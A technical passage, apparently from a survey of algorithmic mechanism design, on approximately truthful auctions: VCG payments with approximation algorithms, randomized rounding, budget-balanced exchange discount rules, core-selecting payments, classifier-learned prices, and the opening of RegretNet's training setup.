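Nisan and Ronen illustrate the danger with a deliberately bad rule, which sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at 2 million dollars, Bob at 1.7 million and Carol at 1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays 1 million. Alice would do better to bid slightly less than Bob and win at that price, but then Bob would want to bid less than Alice. If one of them drops below 1 million while the other stays above it, Carol wins, although she values the item least. An algorithm within 10% of the optimum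 would do better than this rule with honest bids, but the example shows how hard it is to predict the outcome once bidders start adjusting their bids in response to one another.

Because bidders lie only to improve the allocation, Nisan and Ronen propose letting them suggest improvements openly. In their "second chance" mechanism, each bidder reports her valuation and may also submit an appeal, a procedure that produces other inputs for the algorithm to try. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the inputs from the appeals, then keeps the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports. Bidder 1 could report her true 60 for option B and suggest that the algorithm try 70, which would lead it to B without her having to lie. A bidder who knows of a useful lie can do at least as well by reporting honestly and submitting the lie as a suggestion.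 This guarantee is weaker than a dominant strategy because it covers only the lies that bidders can think of and describe in an appeal.

### An auction with many identical units

How small a designer can make the bound depends on how much computing time a smaller ε requires. Kothari and colleagues worked out this computing time for auctions of many identical units. A buyer's bid is a list of unit prices that fall as the quantity rises. For example, she might offer $10 per unit for 5 to 9 units, $8 for 10 to 19, $7 for 20 to 25, and nothing for other quantities. The mechanism also works for reverse auctions, such as a company buying circuit boards from suppliers that offer volume discounts and have limited capacity.

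A simple greedy algorithm would find the best allocation if there were no minimum lots or capacity limits. These constraints make the problem include the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits into a limited space. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that seem intractable. In the procurement version of Kothari and colleagues' generalised knapsack problem, each supplier gives the buyer a list of quantity intervals and unit prices. The buyer must obtain at least $M$ units as cheaply as possible, choosing at most one quantity from each list.

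The algorithm relies on there being an optimal solution in which at most one supplier delivers a quantity strictly inside a price interval. Every other supplier delivers nothing, its full capacity, or a quantity at which one of its unit prices begins. If two suppliers were strictly inside an interval, the buyer could shift units from the more expensive one to the cheaper one until one of them reached an endpoint, and the total cost would not rise.

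The algorithm therefore tries each interval of each supplier as the possible exception. For the other suppliers, it fills in a table, one supplier at a time, with the largest number of units obtainable at each level of cost. With exact costs, this table could be enormous, so the algorithm first finds a rough solution that costs at most twice the optimum, then rounds all costs to multiples of $\varepsilon/n$ times the rough cost, where $n$ is the number of suppliers. The table then has about $n$ rows and $n/\varepsilon$ columns. The rounding errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ times the rough cost, or $2\varepsilon$ times the optimum, so the designer can get the accuracy she wants by halving $\varepsilon$ at the start. If each bid has a bounded number of intervals, there are about $n$ exceptions to try, and the algorithm takes time $O(n^3/\varepsilon)$.

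To compute VCG payments, the buyer must also solve the allocation problem with each winning supplier removed in turn. Starting from scratch each time would multiply the running time by up to $n$. Kothari and colleagues avoid this by building each table twice, once from the first supplier forwards and once from the last supplier backwards. To leave out supplier $i$, the buyer combines the forward row for the suppliers before $i$ with the backward row for the suppliers after $i$. If one allocation takes time $T$, all the payments together take $O(T \log n)$. This assumes that removing any one supplier raises the total cost by at most a constant factor, meaning that no supplier is close to a monopolist.

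These running times grow fairly slowly as the tolerance shrinks. Suppose $n$ similar bidders share the surplus equally. To keep the bound below 1% of each bidder's share, the designer needs an ε of about $0.01/n$, which raises the running time from order $n^3$ to order $n^4$. With a thousand bidders that increase is substantial, but the designer can choose to accept it.

### Exact truthfulness with a restricted set of allocations

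VCG payments remain exactly truthful if the auctioneer fixes a set of allowed allocations before seeing any bids and the approximate algorithm always finds the best one in that set. The mechanism is then ordinary VCG with fewer possible allocations. Nisan and Ronen proved that there is essentially no other way to keep VCG payments truthful in combinatorial auctions, where bidders value bundles of different items. Unless such a mechanism always finds the true optimum, it will sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

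Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, used this approach for auctions of identical units, including auctions with the bids that Kothari and colleagues allow. In the basic version of their mechanism, up to $t$ bidders may receive any quantity, while everyone else must receive a whole number of equal lots. This restriction loses at most $1/(t+1)$ of the surplus, because the best unrestricted allocation can be adjusted to meet it by taking away only one bidder's share. The $t$ bidders whose shares are worth most to them keep what they have. Of the remaining bidders, the one with the most units gives up all of them, which frees enough units to round the others up to whole lots. At least $t$ other bidders have shares worth at least as much as hers, so she accounts for at most $1/(t+1)$ of the surplus.

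To match Kothari and colleagues' accuracy at ε = 0.1, $t$ must be 10. The algorithm then tries leaving quantities unrestricted for every set of up to ten bidders. With 100 bidders, there are about 17 trillion sets of exactly ten, and the algorithm must try many combinations of quantities for each. Kothari and colleagues' $n^3/\varepsilon$ comes to 10 million. Both figures ignore constant factors, but the gap is large enough to make exact truthfulness by this route infeasible at this scale and accuracy.

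Choosing the allowed allocations differently would not remove the problem. Dobzinski and Nisan showed that, unless P = NP, no truthful mechanism with VCG payments can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose the allowed set leaves out some division of all the units among $n$ bidders. If each bidder values her quantity in that division at 1 and anything less at 0, the best total is $n$, but the mechanism gets at most $n - 1$. To guarantee losing less than $1/n$ of the surplus, the auctioneer therefore has to allow every complete division of the units. Finding the best of these is again at least as hard as the knapsack problem.

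Tolerating a small gain from lying sometimes allows a much better surplus guarantee. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) constructs a variant of the multi-unit auction in which no deterministic, exactly truthful, polynomial-time mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal surplus. The variant has, however, an approximation algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Applying VCG payments to this algorithm gives a surplus within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the optimum when bidders are honest, and no bidder can gain more than $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V$ by lying.

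### Random rounding that rewards higher bids

Archer and colleagues took a different route, for auctions in which each bidder wants one particular set of items. The auctioneer knows the sets, so a bidder's type is a single number, the value of her set, and a monotone allocation rule is enough for truthful payments to exist. For a random rule, monotone means that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. There are many copies of each item, and each bidder wants one copy of everything in her set. Finding the best set of winners is still NP-hard, so the auctioneer proceeds as follows:

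1. She sets aside a small fraction $s$ of the copies of each item.
2. She solves a linear program, which gives each bidder $i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1. It maximises the sum of the bids weighted by these numbers, subject to the condition that demand for each item, weighted in the same way, stays within the reduced supply.
3. She selects each bidder independently with probability $x_i$.
4. She drops every selected bidder whose set contains an oversold item.
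5. She drops some of the remaining bidders at random, so that each bidder's overall chance of winning is proportional to $x_i$.

The linear program is easy to solve because it lets bidders win fractionally. The copies set aside in the first step make overselling rare. If no set contains more than $K$ items and there are at least $4(c+1)(1-s)\ln K / s^2$ copies of each item, a selected bidder finds one of her items oversold with probability at most $1/K^c$. For sets of up to ten items, a reserve of 10% and a probability of 1%, this means about 2,500 copies of each item. The mechanism might therefore suit the sale of network capacity or seats, but not a sale of a few spectrum licences.

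The last step is needed because the first four are not monotone. A higher bid never lowers a bidder's own $x_i$, but it can change the other bidders' values in a way that makes overselling more likely. In Archer and colleagues' example, 51 bidders want the only copy of an item. The linear program gives bidder 1 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/100. She wins if she is selected and none of the others are, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.30. When she raises her bid, the probabilities change to 0.51 for her, 0.49 for one rival and 0 for everyone else. Her chance of winning falls to 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26.

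To prevent this, let $q_i$ be the probability that none of bidder $i$'s items are oversold, given that she is selected. It is always more than $q^* = 1 - 2/K^c$. If the auctioneer keeps her with probability $q^*/q_i$ in the last step, her overall chance of winning is exactly $q^* x_i$, which never falls when she raises her bid.

Computing $q_i$ exactly is NP-hard, so the auctioneer estimates $1/q_i$ by repeating the random selection many times. A large enough error in this estimate could make the rule non-monotone again. The solutions to the linear program are fractions with bounded denominators, so a higher bid either leaves $x_i$ unchanged or raises it by at least a certain factor. The rule therefore stays monotone if the error is smaller than this increase. The expected surplus is at least $(1-s)q^*$ times the optimum, or about 88% with the numbers above.

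### Payments for a random allocation

Myerson's formula determines what each bidder should pay on average, but it requires integrating the allocation $x_i$ over all lower bids, and $x_i$ may jump at exponentially many of them. The auctioneer could estimate the integral by rerunning the auction with a randomly chosen lower bid. The estimate is correct on average, but it often produces a negative price, so the seller has to pay the winner.

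Archer and colleagues instead base the price on the random draw that selects the bidder. The auctioneer draws a number $y_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and selects bidder $i$ if $y_i$ is at most $x_i$. If bidder $i$ goes on to win, she pays the lowest bid at which $x_i$ would have reached $y_i$, which the auctioneer can find by repeatedly solving the linear program.

Suppose a bidder's $x_i$ is 0 for bids below 2, 0.3 for bids from 2 to 5, and 0.8 for bids of 5 or more, and her set is worth 6 to her. We ignore overselling for now. If she bids her true value of 6, she wins and pays 2 when $y_i$ is 0.2, wins and pays 5 when it is 0.5, and loses when it is 0.9. Her average payment is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.1, as Myerson's formula requires, and her expected gain is 0.8 × 6 − 3.1 = 1.7. If she bid 4 instead, she would never pay 5, but she would win only when $y_i$ is at most 0.3, and her expected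 gain would fall to 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2.

For any given $y_i$, this is an ordinary threshold price, so honesty is optimal even for a bidder who knows the draw in advance, unless she is selected but one of her items is oversold. In that case, a lie might change the other bidders' numbers and let her win. Such draws occur with probability at most $1/K^c$, so without the final random drop, this pricing rule makes the auction truthful except with that probability.

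It does not quite make the auction truthful in expectation, because a bidder's chance of winning isn't exactly proportional to $x_i$. Without the final drop, that chance may not be monotone in the bid, and with the drop it still reflects the small error in the estimate of $1/q_i$. Archer and colleagues therefore keep the drop and add a correction to the price. The correction applies only when $y_i$ lands in a band just above one of the values $x_i$ would have taken at a lower bid, and the designer can make these bands as narrow as they like. The complete mechanism is truthful in expectation. It is also truthful except with probability at most $1/K^c$ plus the small probability of landing in a band.

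### Attitudes to risk

Truthfulness in expectation is suitable only for risk-neutral bidders. Truthfulness with high probability is also suitable for other bidders, provided that they ignore a small chance that lying would have benefited them. Archer and colleagues give an example in which only truthfulness in expectation holds, because a bidder can lie about which items she wants.

Bidder 1 values items B and C together at 2. Bidder 2 wants A and B, bidder 3 wants A and C, and each values the pair at 1.5. The reduced supply is one copy of each item, but the seller has enough spare copies that overselling never happens. If everyone is honest, the linear program gives each bidder a 1/2 probability of winning. Bidder 1 would have the same probability with any lower positive bid, so she pays nothing when she wins. She gains either 2 or 0, and 1 on average. If she asks for all three items, she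 wins with probability 1 and pays 1.5, so she always gains 0.5. This lie halves her expected gain, so a risk-neutral bidder has no reason to tell it. But the lie does better than honesty in half of all draws, and a sufficiently cautious bidder would prefer a certain 0.5 to an even chance of 2 or nothing. The high-probability guarantee therefore depends on the auctioneer knowing the sets.

A seller willing to bear the risk can make truthfulness in expectation work for risk-averse bidders too. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2012) keeps the allocation rule and changes only the payments, so that an honest bidder receives her expected gain whatever happens. The bidder with a value of 6 and an expected gain of 1.7 would pay 4.3 if she won and receive 1.7 if she lost. Her average payment is still 0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 1.7 = 3.1. A lie can't raise her average gain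 and can only add risk, so a risk-averse bidder has no reason to lie. The seller doesn't need to know how risk-averse the bidder is.

This insurance requires the seller to pay losing bidders, which may attract people who have no interest in the items. Even with it, a bidder who enjoys risk may still want to lie. The seller also needs to know each bidder's expected gain, and Dughmi and Peres warn that estimating it by random sampling may not be good enough. In Archer and colleagues' mechanism, the auctioneer doesn't know exactly how likely a bidder is to win, so their high-probability guarantee is probably a more practical protection against risk aversion there than insurance.

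For risk-neutral bidders, randomness also removes the running-time barrier that Dobzinski and Nisan found. Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009), in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, let the auctioneer choose among lotteries. Each lottery carries out one allocation with a probability between 1 − ε and 1, and otherwise gives nobody anything. Allocations in round quantities, such as multiples of a large power of two, get higher probabilities. This narrows the candidates for the best lottery to a small number, so the auctioneer can find it exactly in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. With VCG payments, honesty is then exactly optimal in expectation. *Algorithms as Mechanisms* (2015) cites a later extension to every surplus-maximisation problem that has a similarly fast approximation algorithm and a "packing" structure, in which participants compete for limited supplies.

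These results weaken the case for Kothari and colleagues' tolerance, since a designer with risk-neutral bidders can have a γ of zero in expectation and still compute a near-optimal allocation in polynomial time. But she must be willing to cancel the entire sale at random. Dobzinski and Vondrák showed that a mechanism of this type that always sells every unit can't guarantee appreciably more than half of the optimum in polynomial time, even with two bidders, unless RP ≠ NP, another widely believed conjecture about computation, is false. A government that has announced a sale of emission permits, for example, may find it easier to defend a small incentive to lie than a lottery that occasionally leaves every permit unsold.

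## Choosing payments for a fixed allocation rule

Even when the best allocation is easy to find, a designer may be unable to charge VCG payments because they would make the market run at a loss or let the winners pay less than a losing bidder offered. For some other allocation rules, no truthful payments exist. In these cases, the designer can keep the allocation rule and look for payments that leave participants little to gain by lying.

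### Exchanges that must balance their budget

In an exchange, several buyers trade with several sellers, and VCG payments usually cost the operator money. *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges* (Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso, 2001) gives an example with four participants. The first will sell item A for at least $10, and the second will sell item B for at least $5. The third will pay $51 for both items, and the fourth will pay $40 for both. The best trade gives both items to the third participant, for a surplus of 51 − 10 − 5 = 36 dollars. If either seller were absent, there would be no trade, so VCG pays each seller their asking price plus the whole $36, which comes to $46 and $41. The winning buyer pays $40, so the exchange loses $47, which is more than the surplus from the trade.

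Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a perfect remedy. One option is to keep the mechanism truthful and give up some trades. If everyone trades single units of the same good, the operator can rank the bids and asks, cancel the least valuable worthwhile trade, then charge the remaining buyers its bid and pay the remaining sellers its ask. Parkes and colleagues expect participants to object when an exchange cancels a trade that is worthwhile according to the bids, and they doubt that such schemes extend easily to bundles. Their exchange therefore always carries out the set of trades with the highest reported surplus and adjusts only the payments.

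They write each payment as a discount $\Delta_i$ from the participant's reported value for her trade:

$$p_i = \hat v_i(x^*) - \Delta_i.$$

For a seller, $\hat v_i(x^*)$ is the negative of her asking price, and a negative payment is money she receives. If $V$ is the total reported surplus and $V_{-i}$ is the best total without participant $i$, her VCG discount is $\Delta_i^{\text{VCG}} = V - V_{-i}$. The budget balances if the discounts add up to no more than $V$, and honest participants never lose if no discount is negative. In the example, the VCG discounts are 36, 36 and 11, which add up to 83, but the operator has only 36 to give away.

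### Regret equals the missing discount

Suppose the operator never charges anyone less than the VCG payment, so that $\Delta_i \le \Delta_i^{\text{VCG}}$ for all possible reports. Then a participant's ex post regret is at most the part of her VCG discount that she doesn't receive:

$$\text{regret}_i \;\le\; \Delta_i^{\text{VCG}} - \Delta_i.$$

The proof takes the other reports as fixed. If she is honest, her utility is $\Delta_i$. If she lies, she pays at least the VCG payment for the same reports, so she does no better than she would with the same lie under VCG. Under VCG, no lie gives her more than the $\Delta_i^{\text{VCG}}$ she would get from honesty. Her gain from lying is therefore at most $\Delta_i^{\text{VCG}} - \Delta_i$, however her lie affects the other discounts. If the operator finds the allocation with an approximate algorithm, the same argument works after adding to this bound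 the $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V$ that Kothari and colleagues allow for the algorithm's error.

With an exact allocation, a participant who knows the other reports can get as close to this bound as she likes. She lowers her reported value for every trade by slightly less than her VCG discount. The exchange still includes her because she adds a little to the surplus, and she never pays more than her bid. In the example, the seller of A can ask for just under $46 and get it. So her regret equals the part of her VCG discount that she doesn't receive, and choosing payments means deciding which participants get less than their full discount.

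Suppose the surplus is 100 and three traders have VCG discounts of 90, 40 and 20. These total 150, so the discounts must be cut by 50 in total. Parkes and colleagues derive several rules by minimising different measures of distance from the VCG discounts. Their "threshold" rule cuts every discount by the same amount $C$, but never below zero, and uses the smallest $C$ that balances the budget. Here $C$ is 50/3, or about 16.67. The "fractional" rule multiplies every discount by the same factor, here two thirds. The "large" rule pays the largest discounts in full, and the "small" rule pays the smallest in full. In the table, both give any leftover surplus to the next trader in line.

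| Rule | Discounts | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 73.33, 23.33, 3.33 | 16.67, 16.67, 16.67 |
| Fractional | 60, 26.67, 13.33 | 30, 13.33, 6.67 |
| Large | 90, 10, 0 | 0, 30, 20 |
| Small | 40, 40, 20 | 50, 0, 0 |

Total regret is 50 under all four rules, since each gives away the whole surplus. The threshold rule has the smallest maximum regret, 16.67, compared with 30 for the fractional rule. It minimizes maximum regret for every set of reports, so a designer who wants the smallest worst-case γ should choose it.

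The threshold rule also tends to make small lies useless. When a trader lowers her bid by a dollar, the surplus and her own VCG discount both fall by a dollar. If the other VCG discounts stay the same, so does $C$, and she pays what she paid before. The trader with the VCG discount of 90 would have to lower her bid by more than 73.33 to save anything. Under the fractional rule, lowering her bid by one dollar would save her about 13 cents.

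This protection holds only if her trade would still go ahead without any one of the others. In the exchange with four participants it would not, because each seller needs the other. The threshold rule sets $C$ at 18 there, and the seller of A receives 10 + 18 = 28 dollars. If she asks for 14 instead of 10, the surplus and both sellers' VCG discounts fall to 32. $C$ then falls to 16 and she receives 14 + 16 = 30 dollars, so her payment rises by half of the increase in her asking price.

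### When traders shade their bids

The threshold rule minimises what a fully informed trader can gain by misreporting, but traders usually have to bid without knowing the others' bids. In *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Exchanges*, Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso simulated exchanges with 5 to 20 participants, 50 goods and 100 bids and asks. They assumed that everyone shades all their bids and asks by the same percentage, and looked for a rough equilibrium.

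| Rule | Shading | Share of possible surplus achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 88% |
| Threshold | 22% | 86% |
| Fractional | 32% | 78% |
| Small | 48% | 58% |
| No discounts | 48% | 58% |

The large rule did slightly better than the threshold rule, although its worst-case regret is higher. Parkes and colleagues argue that traders with large VCG discounts can shade a lot with little risk of losing the trade, so it is most important to prevent their lies. A trader with a small discount is already close to losing, so the risk deters her. In a simplified model where the lowest winning bid is uniformly distributed around the trader's value, the large rule stops all shading for as little as half the cost of VCG discounts.

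Parkes and colleagues still preferred the threshold rule. Under the large rule, a trader gets either her full VCG discount or none, so her payment is very sensitive to her bid. A trader who would get no discount can often bid far above her value to make her VCG discount look like the largest, and then receive all of it.

Lubin (*Games and Meta-Games*, 2014) later analysed the problem as a game between the designer and the traders. He describes a trader by her potential profit ψ, which is her bid minus the lowest bid that would still win. Each of the rules above adds a charge $r(\psi)$ to that lowest winning bid. In the simplest version of the game, a trader knows only the density $f$ of potential profits, and lowers all her bids by a constant $s$. The designer then chooses $r$ to minimise the average regret of honest traders, provided that the charges still raise enough money after traders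 lower their bids.

Both the average regret and the money raised are linear in $r$. The best rule therefore charges either nothing or the entire potential profit at each level of ψ, so the threshold rule, which charges most traders something in between, is not optimal by this criterion. A charge at ψ raises money from traders who have shaded by $s$ and whose true potential profit is ψ + s, but it also adds to the regret of honest traders at ψ. The designer therefore raises the most money per unit of regret where $f(\psi + s)/f(\psi)$ is highest. If large profits are fairly common (a heavy-tailed distribution), this ratio rises with ψ, so traders with large profits should pay, as under the small rule. With a light tail the ratio falls, which favours the large rule. For an exponential distribution the ratio is constant, and the rules do equally well by this criterion.

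This may explain a conflict in the evidence. According to Lubin, he and Parkes found in 2009 that the small rule often worked well in approximate equilibrium, whereas in the 2001 simulations it did no better than giving no discounts. The profits in the 2009 work fitted a family of distributions that includes heavy-tailed ones. A designer who wants to beat the threshold rule therefore has to know the distribution of profits fairly well, and a wrong guess could lead to poor results. Lubin finds the small rule hard to defend in practice, because it gives nothing to the traders who would get the most under VCG.

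### Core-selecting auctions

An auction with a single seller has no budget problem, but the VCG outcome can lie outside the core, as in the licence sale where both winners paid nothing. A core-selecting payment rule charges enough that no group of bidders has offered the seller more than she receives. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022), in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, write the condition as

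$$\sum_{i \in W \setminus C} p_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in C} \hat v_i(x^C) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat v_i(x^*)$$

for every group $C$ of bidders, where $W$ is the set of winners and $x^C$ is the best allocation if only the group takes part. Winners outside the group must together pay at least what their presence costs the group.

The condition uses reported values, so it doesn't contradict Goeree and Lien's impossibility theorem, which concerns true values. Robert Day and Paul Milgrom, who were among those who proposed core-selecting auctions, argued that reported values are the ones that matter to the seller. A government, for example, wants to be sure that nobody can point to a higher offer it turned down.

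If $C$ contains everyone except bidder $i$, the condition requires $i$ to pay at least her VCG payment. Core payments are therefore never below VCG payments, and, as in exchanges, a winner's regret is the amount by which her payment exceeds her VCG payment. Total regret is thus smallest when the seller's revenue is as low as the core allows, a result that Bünz and colleagues credit to Day and Milgrom. Lubin and Parkes describe Day and Milgrom's rule as minimising the largest regret, but low revenue alone doesn't guarantee this, because the largest regret also depends on how the total payment is divided among the winners.

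Suppose bidder 1 offers $9 for item A, bidder 2 offers $8 for item B, and bidder 3 offers $10 for both. Bidders 1 and 2 win, and their VCG payments are $10 − $8 = $2 and $10 − $9 = $1. Core payments must total at least $10, so the winners have to pay another $7 between them. The usual rule, called the quadratic or VCG-nearest rule, picks the point closest to the VCG payments in the lowest-revenue part of the core. Here it adds $3.50 to each payment, so bidder 1 pays $5.50 and bidder 2 pays $4.50. A simple alternative picks the point closest to zero, so each winner pays $5.

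| Rule | Payments | Regret | Saving from bidding $1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG-nearest | 5.50 and 4.50 | 3.50 and 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero-nearest | 5 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 0 |

The VCG-nearest rule minimises the largest regret, but a bidder can gain from a small lie. If bidder 1 lowers her bid from 9 to 8, her own VCG payment stays at 2 but bidder 2's rises from 1 to 2, so the winners' VCG payments fall 6 short of the core instead of 7. The winners split this shortfall equally, so bidder 1 pays 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, and bidder 2 pays the extra 0.5. Under the zero-nearest rule, the winners' payments don't change until one of them bids below 5.

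Aytek Erdil and Paul Klemperer argued in 2010 for a reference point that doesn't depend on the bids, because it gives bidders less reason to deviate slightly from the truth. Lubin and Parkes describe Erdil and Klemperer's approach as first minimising a version of the largest regret, then using marginal incentives to choose among the rules that tie. Lubin objects that marginal incentives give no guidance when a large lie is the bidder's best option. In the example, bidder 2 gains nothing by bidding 7 or 6 under the zero-nearest rule, but could save $4 by bidding just over 1.

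### Core payments in equilibrium

The VCG-nearest rule is the most widely used core-selecting rule. Governments have used it in combinatorial clock auctions, a format used to sell more than $20 billion of spectrum. Although its payments are close to VCG payments, bids can still be far from bidders' true values. Suppose two small bidders each want one item, with values uniform between 0 and 1, and a large bidder wants both, with a value uniform between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, the large bidder bids her true value, and each small bidder bids about 0.17 less than hers, or zero if her value is lower than that. The auction achieves about 98% of the possible surplus.

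Bünz and colleagues used an equilibrium-finding algorithm to compare 366 core-selecting rules in 29 versions of this setting. They measured surplus, revenue and the distance between equilibrium bids and true values. Seven rules beat the VCG-nearest rule on all three measures in every version. The zero-nearest rule was not among the seven, but on average it brought bids 13% closer to true values than the VCG-nearest rule, raised revenue by about 7% and raised surplus by 0.9%. In a larger auction with eight items and six bidders, where the researchers could test only a few rules, the zero-nearest rule performed best overall, with bids 36% closer to true values than under the VCG-nearest rule, 4% more revenue and 2% more surplus. Weighting the VCG-nearest rule by reserve prices, as Canada did in its 2019 spectrum auction, made almost no difference in this larger auction.

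The successful rules all gave bidders with high values better incentives than the VCG-nearest rule did. Bünz and colleagues suggest that this helped because shading by bidders with high values is more likely to give the items to the wrong bidder. The core-selecting rule matters only when the small bidders together outbid the large one, and in those cases the small bidders' values tend to be high. The finding agrees with Parkes and colleagues' simulations but not with the later success of the small rule in exchanges. Bünz and colleagues think structural differences between auctions and exchanges may explain the disagreement.

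These results assume that bidders know the distribution of values and will lie for any gain, however small. Using a tolerance γ assumes instead that bidders don't bother to lie for a small gain. If each bidder in the three-bidder example would lie only to gain more than $3.75, both winners would be honest under the VCG-nearest rule, but bidder 2 could have reason to lie under the zero-nearest rule. Minimizing the largest regret is therefore the right goal only if the designer can make that regret too small for bidders to bother lying. Otherwise, how bidders behave in equilibrium matters more.

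### Reading prices off a classifier

All these rules start from VCG payments, which are of little help when the allocation rule does not aim to maximise surplus. Consider a rule that assigns one of two items to each of two participants and makes the smaller of their two values as large as possible. Participant 2 values item A at 5 and item B at 4. Participant 1 has one of two types:

| Participant 1's type | Value of A | Value of B | Smaller value if 1 gets A | Smaller value if 1 gets B | Participant 1 gets |
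|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Low | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A |

Suppose participant 1 pays $d$ more for A than for B. The high type prefers A by 4, so she gains 4 − d by posing as the low type if $d < 4$. The low type prefers A by only 2, so she gains d − 2 by posing as the high type if $d > 2$. No price difference makes both types honest. With $d = 3$, each gains 1 by lying. If three quarters of participants are high types, raising $d$ to 4 lowers average regret from 1 to 0.5, because high types then gain nothing by lying and low types gain 2.

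For realistic problems, a designer can't find the best prices by hand. *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers* (Dütting, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) presents a method, first published in 2012, for learning them from examples. The designer draws many sets of types from a known distribution and runs the allocation rule on each. This produces training data for a classifier, a program that learns to predict a label from an input. The input is all participants' reports, and the label is what participant $i$ receives.

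A discriminant-based classifier computes a score for every possible outcome and predicts the outcome with the highest score. Dütting and colleagues require the score to have the form

$$h(o) = v_i(o) - t(o, v_{-i}),$$

where $o$ is an outcome for participant $i$ and $t$ is a function that the classifier learns. After training, the designer uses $t(o, v_{-i})$ as the price of outcome $o$. The idea comes from a property of truthful mechanisms: each participant faces a price for every outcome, and the mechanism gives her the outcome with the highest value minus price. If the classifier always predicted the allocation correctly, its prices would therefore make the allocation rule exactly truthful.

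The price may depend on the outcome and on the other participants' reports, but it may depend on participant $i$'s own report only through the outcome. Otherwise she could choose whichever report gets her the same outcome at the lowest price. With this restriction, she can gain only by changing what she receives, so tiny lies almost never help her.

The restriction also connects prediction errors to regret. Suppose the allocation rule gives an honest participant outcome $o$. If she lies, she gets some outcome $o'$ at the price $t(o', v_{-i})$, which her lie can't change, so her utility is $h(o')$. Therefore

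$$\text{regret}_i \;\le\; \max_{o'} h(o') - h(o).$$

The right-hand side is zero when the classifier predicts correctly, and otherwise it is the margin by which the wrong outcome outscored the right one. If the classifier errs with probability $\delta$ and the margin never exceeds $H$, expected ex post regret is at most $\delta H$. If the participant can obtain every outcome through some report, regret equals the margin. In that case, a classifier trained to minimise the average margin also minimises expected ex post regret among the price functions it can represent.

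Regret depends on the size of the classifier's errors as well as their number. In the example with two types, when $d = 3$ the classifier is wrong about both types, but only by 1 each. When $d = 4$, the high type is indifferent between the items, so the classifier can be right about her, but it is wrong about the low type by 2. If the types are equally common, average regret is 1 in both cases. Dütting and colleagues likewise found low expected regret in experiments where the classifier was only moderately accurate.

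They trained the classifier with a structural support vector machine, a method suited to problems with very many labels, and tested it in three settings where no truthful payments were available. They compared the learned prices with simple payments based on the VCG formula:

| Setting | Allocation rule | Regret under learned prices |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auction, each bidder wants one of a few bundles | Greedy algorithm | Similar to VCG-based payments |
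| One item for each participant | Largest possible minimum value | Much lower than VCG-based payments |
| Combinatorial auction, values built up from pairs of items | Greedy algorithm | Lower than VCG-based payments when there are many items |

Learning helped most in the second setting, where the allocation rule is not designed to maximize surplus. In the third, restricting to pairs keeps training manageable even though the number of bundles grows exponentially, and it allowed tests with tens of items. The result from the first setting suggests that learned payments may improve little on VCG-based ones when the allocation rule approximately maximizes surplus.

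### Honest participants who lose money

Under learned prices, an honest participant can pay more than her outcome is worth to her. This happens when the allocation rule gives her a bundle that the classifier scores below zero. If she could have received nothing and paid nothing by reporting no interest, her loss also counts towards her regret. But average regret can be small even if a few participants lose money, and those few may refuse to take part.

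Dütting and colleagues reduce such losses in two ways. During training, they penalise classification errors more heavily, especially errors that would leave an honest participant worse off. This worked well in their experiments. After training, they adjust the prices, or even the allocation, to reduce or eliminate the remaining losses. These adjustments can raise regret. For instance, if the designer lowers the price of every bundle, a participant who wins nothing when she reports honestly may now want to exaggerate her values to win one. In the third setting, the learned prices balanced regret and losses better than the VCG-based payments.

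Some of these problems have exactly truthful alternatives. Dütting and colleagues cite methods by Bei and Huang and by Hartline and co-authors that turn an allocation rule into a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism with almost the same expected surplus. But each run of such a mechanism applies the allocation rule to many randomly altered copies of the problem, and the number of copies can become unmanageable when participants have values for many bundles. The methods also preserve only surplus, so they don't suit a rule that protects the worst-off participant. A learned price function requires heavy computation during training, but each auction then needs only one run of the allocation rule.

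The training does not account for revenue. A designer who wants more revenue has to change the allocation rule and retrain the prices. Later neural auctions learn both the allocation rule and the prices.

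## Training the allocation and the payments together

A seller who wants to maximize revenue has to choose allocations and payments together. For a single buyer whose values for two items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best truthful mechanism offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86. It earns 0.549 on average, compared with 0.5 from selling each item separately at 1/2. Myerson solved the problem for one item and any number of bidders in 1981, but as of mid-2026 nobody had found a formula for the best mechanism with two bidders and two items with uniform values.

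In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting and colleagues search for such auctions numerically. Their method, RegretNet, represents an auction as two neural networks, which are functions with thousands of adjustable weights. Both take all the bids as input. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the probabilities for an item never add up to more than 1. For each bidder, the payment network outputs the fraction of her allocation's reported value that she pays. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her allocation is worth to her on average. But unlike the classifier-based prices in the previous section, her payment depends directly on her own bid, so she may be able to save money by bidding less, and training has to remove this incentive.

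### The training loop

The designer looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i p_i^w(v)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_v\big[\text{regret}_i^w(v)\big] = 0 \text{ for every bidder } i.$$

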